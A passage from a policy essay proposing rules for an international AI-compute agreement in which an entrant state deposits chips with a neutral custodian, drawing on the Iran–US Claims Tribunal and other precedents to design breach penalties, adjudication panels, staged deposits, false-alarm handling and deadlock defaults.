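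A second arrangement lasted much longer. The accords moved American companies' claims against Iran from American courts to a new tribunal in The Hague. To make sure winners were paid, $1 billion of Iran's money went into a security account at a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank. Iran had to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million, until every award against Iran had been paid.

Each government appoints three of the tribunal's nine members, and those six choose the other three. If they can't agree, an outside authority chooses them. Decisions need a simple majority, so neither government can veto a payment. Once the tribunal makes an award, the money moves from the account without Iran's consent.

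The tribunal has paid American claimants more than $2 billion, over decades in which the two countries had no diplomatic relations. But in 1984 two Iranian members attacked a Swedish colleague, and the tribunal stopped most of its work for months until Iran replaced them. The account fell below its minimum in 1992 and stayed there. The tribunal ruled in 2000 that Iran was violating its duty to refill it, but it had no further money to seize. The account also protected only one side, since Iranian claimants had no similar fund.

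Chips can't wait for decades. More than forty years after the accords, the tribunal still had cases between the two governments to settle.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can block the decision | What happens if nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA fuel bank | The director general, on conditions set in advance | The board, indirectly, and transit countries in practice | The uranium stays in the bank |
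| Security account | A majority of the tribunal | Neither government, though its appointees can cause delay | The money stays in the account |
| UN snapback | Any participant in the deal can start it | The Council, if no permanent member vetoes | The sanctions return |

The last column matters most when relations are bad, because a party that benefits from the default outcome has a strong incentive to prevent a decision.

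### What should count as a breach

The rules for the entrant's 60,000 chips could start with a list of specific acts that trigger return or forfeiture, such as a forbidden training run, a hidden site, a refusal to admit inspectors, or a founding member's failure to deliver a benefit by its due date. These are easier to establish than "threats", the word Araghchi relied on, which is too vague to trigger anything automatically. The two sides should lodge a single signed text with the custodian, in every language they intend to rely on, and agree that statements to the press do not change it.

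The entrant should also name the office that can speak for it, because a custodian that received contradictory instructions from a president and a security council would have to guess which to obey. In October, Vance said Washington was unsure how Tehran made decisions in the negotiations (Bogage, 2026, *Exclusive-In interview, US Vice President Vance says Iran must cut enrichment*).

Penalties should rise with the offence:

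| Breach by the entrant | Evidence needed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A late report or a failed sensor | The custodian's log | Reduced remote access if the fault lasts over 14 days |
| Up to 1,000 undeclared chips | The chips themselves | Two deposited chips for each hidden one |
| A larger hidden site, or a forbidden run that the entrant stops when challenged | Two independent kinds of evidence | 15,000 chips |
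| A forbidden run that the entrant finishes or refuses to stop | Two independent kinds of evidence | The whole deposit |

If any breach forfeited all 60,000 chips, an entrant that had already committed a small breach would have nothing more to lose by committing a large one. Entrants would also know that judges might hesitate to take $1.9 billion of a country's property over a few hundred undeclared chips.

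If the entrant shuts out the inspectors, they can't collect the evidence that these penalties require. The refusal should therefore count as a breach, and the entrant should forfeit 15,000 chips after 14 days. An exception is necessary if a founding member attacks the entrant, because inspection reports might help the attacker choose targets. Inspections could then stop, but the founding members' right to claim any chips would stop too.

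The founding members should not get the forfeited chips. A joint project short of compute would have a motive to find violations if each violation brought it another 15,000 chips. The custodian could instead destroy the chips, or lend them to hospitals and universities in countries outside the dispute, with limits on what they run.

### Who would judge, and how quickly

Following the Algiers model, the panel could have nine members, with three from the founding states, three from the entrant and three from elsewhere. Forfeiture would require five votes, so the members from the founding states would have to persuade at least two neutral members. An outside authority should be ready to fill an empty seat within days, and the panel should be able to decide even if a member walks out.

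The panel also has to be fast. The 2015 deal allowed about 35 days for its commission and ministers to consider a dispute, then 30 more for the Security Council. The entrant needs 72 days to complete a run of 10^26 operations on the 40,000 chips it keeps. If inspectors discovered the run on the tenth day, a procedure of about 65 days would end three days after the run did. By then it would be too late to offer to let the entrant keep most of its deposit in exchange for stopping.

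A quicker procedure could separate suspension from forfeiture. The key holders described earlier could cut off remote use on fairly weak evidence when the weekly licence expired, because they could restore it just as easily. The panel would have 14 days to confirm the suspension and another 21 to decide on forfeiture. Including the week's wait for the licence to expire, a complaint on day 10 would lead to a decision by day 52 at the latest, when the run would be about 70 percent complete.

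Software could automate some steps. *Smart treaties* (2025) examines software that would hold states' money and pay out penalties under a treaty. The software can only pay out money it already holds, so the parties would have to deposit enough in advance to cover every penalty and allow for swings in the value of the cryptocurrency it used. Software could also let a chip licence lapse on a fixed date, but it can't move the servers or decide whether an unusual power reading came from a training run or a faulty cooling pump.

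### When the founding members are at fault

The rules for return should be as precise as the rules for forfeiture. Suppose the founding members owe the entrant access to a model by 1 March. If they haven't provided it by 31 March, the custodian should start returning the chips linked to that benefit, without a vote. The founding members could take the matter to the panel only by claiming that the entrant had itself committed a breach, and only if they had made that claim before the benefit fell due. Otherwise they could invent an accusation whenever they missed a date.

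Returning 15,000 chips could take weeks, so the custodian should give the entrant control before it ships the hardware. Within a day, it could switch the chips to a licence that only the entrant can renew. The need to ship the chips back is one more reason to put the site in a neutral state. If the site were on a founding member's territory and that member broke its promise, it could block the shipment at the airport.

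Returning the chips may not fully compensate the entrant. If they were in sealed storage and prices fell by a third each year, the entrant would get back hardware worth $560 million after three years, down from $1.9 billion. The founding members could cover the $1.3 billion loss with a security account of their own, which they would have to fill at the start to avoid a shortfall like Iran's. An entrant that had used its chips remotely throughout would be owed much less, because the chips would have aged at home too.

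Aging chips also weaken the threat of forfeiture, even though they can still do as many calculations as before. The entrant should be allowed to exchange them for newer ones with the same total capacity in H100-equivalents, and be required to do so once the deposit's market value falls below an agreed share of its original value. The custodian should receive and test the new chips before it releases the old ones. It would then have to destroy the old chips or count them against the number the entrant may keep at home. Otherwise, each upgrade would give the entrant a spare cluster.

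An entrant may also want to leave without having done anything wrong. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* doesn't recommend a withdrawal clause when no state of concern remains outside the agreement, partly because of controversial uses of such clauses in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the treaty limiting missile defences. But a chip deposit with no exit would be hard to distinguish from confiscation. A year's notice seems a reasonable compromise. The entrant would lose access to new methods on the first day and get its chips back in four shipments during the following year, provided inspections continued until the last shipment.

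### Four deposits for four benefits

The staged handover suggested by Libya's experience could consist of four deposits of 15,000 chips, each worth about $470 million:

| Total in custody | Benefit the entrant receives | What the entrant can lose | What the founding members can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | Tools for defending its computer networks | $470 million of chips and future updates | Copies of the tools |
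| 30,000 | Remote use of the project's models | $940 million of chips and its access | Whatever the entrant has learned from the models |
| 45,000 | A vote on the budget and posts for its engineers | $1.4 billion of chips, its vote and the posts | Everything its engineers have seen |
| 60,000 | The project's training methods | $1.9 billion of chips and its membership | The methods themselves |

The order of the benefits matters because the founding members can cancel a vote or a password but can't make the entrant forget a training method. In the earlier example with invented figures, an insincere entrant lost 5 for each batch it gave up, and full membership was worth 16 to it. Suppose the four benefits are worth 1, 2, 4 and 9 to that entrant, in the order of the table. If it leaves after any stage, it will have gained 1, 3, 7 or 16 in total and lost 5, 10, 15 or 20, so it always loses more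 than it gains. If the founding members taught it the methods first, it could leave after the first stage, having gained 9 and lost 5.

A sincere entrant, which loses 2 per batch and values membership at 10, also needs every stage to be worth more than 2. If it values the network tools at only 1, it has to trust the founding members to make up the difference later. They could add something to the first stage that a sincere entrant would value more than a cheat would, such as help running its hospitals' software on fewer chips.

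Within each stage, the custodian can do what Algeria did in 1981. The founding members give the custodian the access keys or signed documents before the chips arrive. It counts and tests the chips, certifies that all 15,000 are there, and releases the benefit the same day. If some are missing, it returns what each side put in, so neither has to trust the other for longer than the tests take.

The early deposits give the founding members limited protection. After the first deposit, the entrant would still have 85,000 chips at home and could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 34 days. The same run would take 41 days after the second deposit, 53 after the third, and 72 after the fourth. Inspections must therefore start with the first deposit. To stretch the run to two years, the four deposits would have to be 24,000 chips each, plus the monthly top-ups.

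After the fourth exchange, the temptation to cheat also shifts from the entrant to the founding members. Until then, the founding members have a reason to behave well because they want more chips. Afterwards they have all 60,000, and the entrant depends on them for every new model. The return rules are most useful then, just when the founding members may feel they no longer need them. If benefits fell due every three months, the entrant could regularly check whether the founding members still intended to keep the bargain.

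### False accusations

An honest entrant is likely to face a false accusation eventually. If a monitoring system checks the entrant every month and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of innocent months, an honest entrant has a 45 percent chance of at least one false alarm over five years.

If the founding members require two independent systems to raise the alarm in the same month, that chance drops to 0.6 percent. The chance of catching a violation in a given month also falls, but only from 90 to 81 percent. If the entrant cheats in one month out of fifty, a single alarm would be correct about 65 percent of the time, and a double alarm more than 99 percent. Under these assumptions, a single alarm would justify an inspection or a short suspension, but not the destruction of $470 million of hardware.

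The two systems have to be independent, which is hard to ensure. A power cut could cause false readings on both an electricity meter and a network monitor, and two intelligence reports may come from the same defector. The panel should ask how each accuser obtained its information before counting the reports as two kinds of evidence. Founding members will sometimes have to drop a case to protect a source.

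The founding members might accuse the entrant of a violation in bad faith, to avoid delivering a benefit or to force it to give way in a trade dispute. A failed accusation should therefore carry a penalty. The founding members could pay for the computing lost during the suspension. After a second failed accusation, they could also lose, for six months, the right to suspend access on their own. The penalties shouldn't be too severe, or the founding members would ignore weak signs of a real violation.

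### Deadlock

The neutral members may split, or refuse to vote because a powerful neighbour has threatened them. If deadlock led to forfeiture, as it leads to sanctions under snapback, the founding members could take the chips by preventing a decision. If it led to immediate return, the entrant could get them back the same way, perhaps during a forbidden run.

A default that neither side likes would be better. The chips could stay in custody and run only an agreed list of civilian jobs, such as hospital and payment systems, while the founding members kept supplying existing models but no new methods. The entrant would lose the freedom to use most of its chips. The founding members would have to keep paying for membership benefits and would gain no hardware.

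This can't go on forever either, because the chips keep ageing. After 90 days, the outside authority could appoint three new neutral members to decide within a month. If they also failed to decide, the custodian could return the chips one batch at a time, last deposit first, and the founding members could withdraw the matching benefits at the same pace. Both sides would then be roughly where they started, except that the entrant's chips would be older and the founding members would have already shared some of their secrets.
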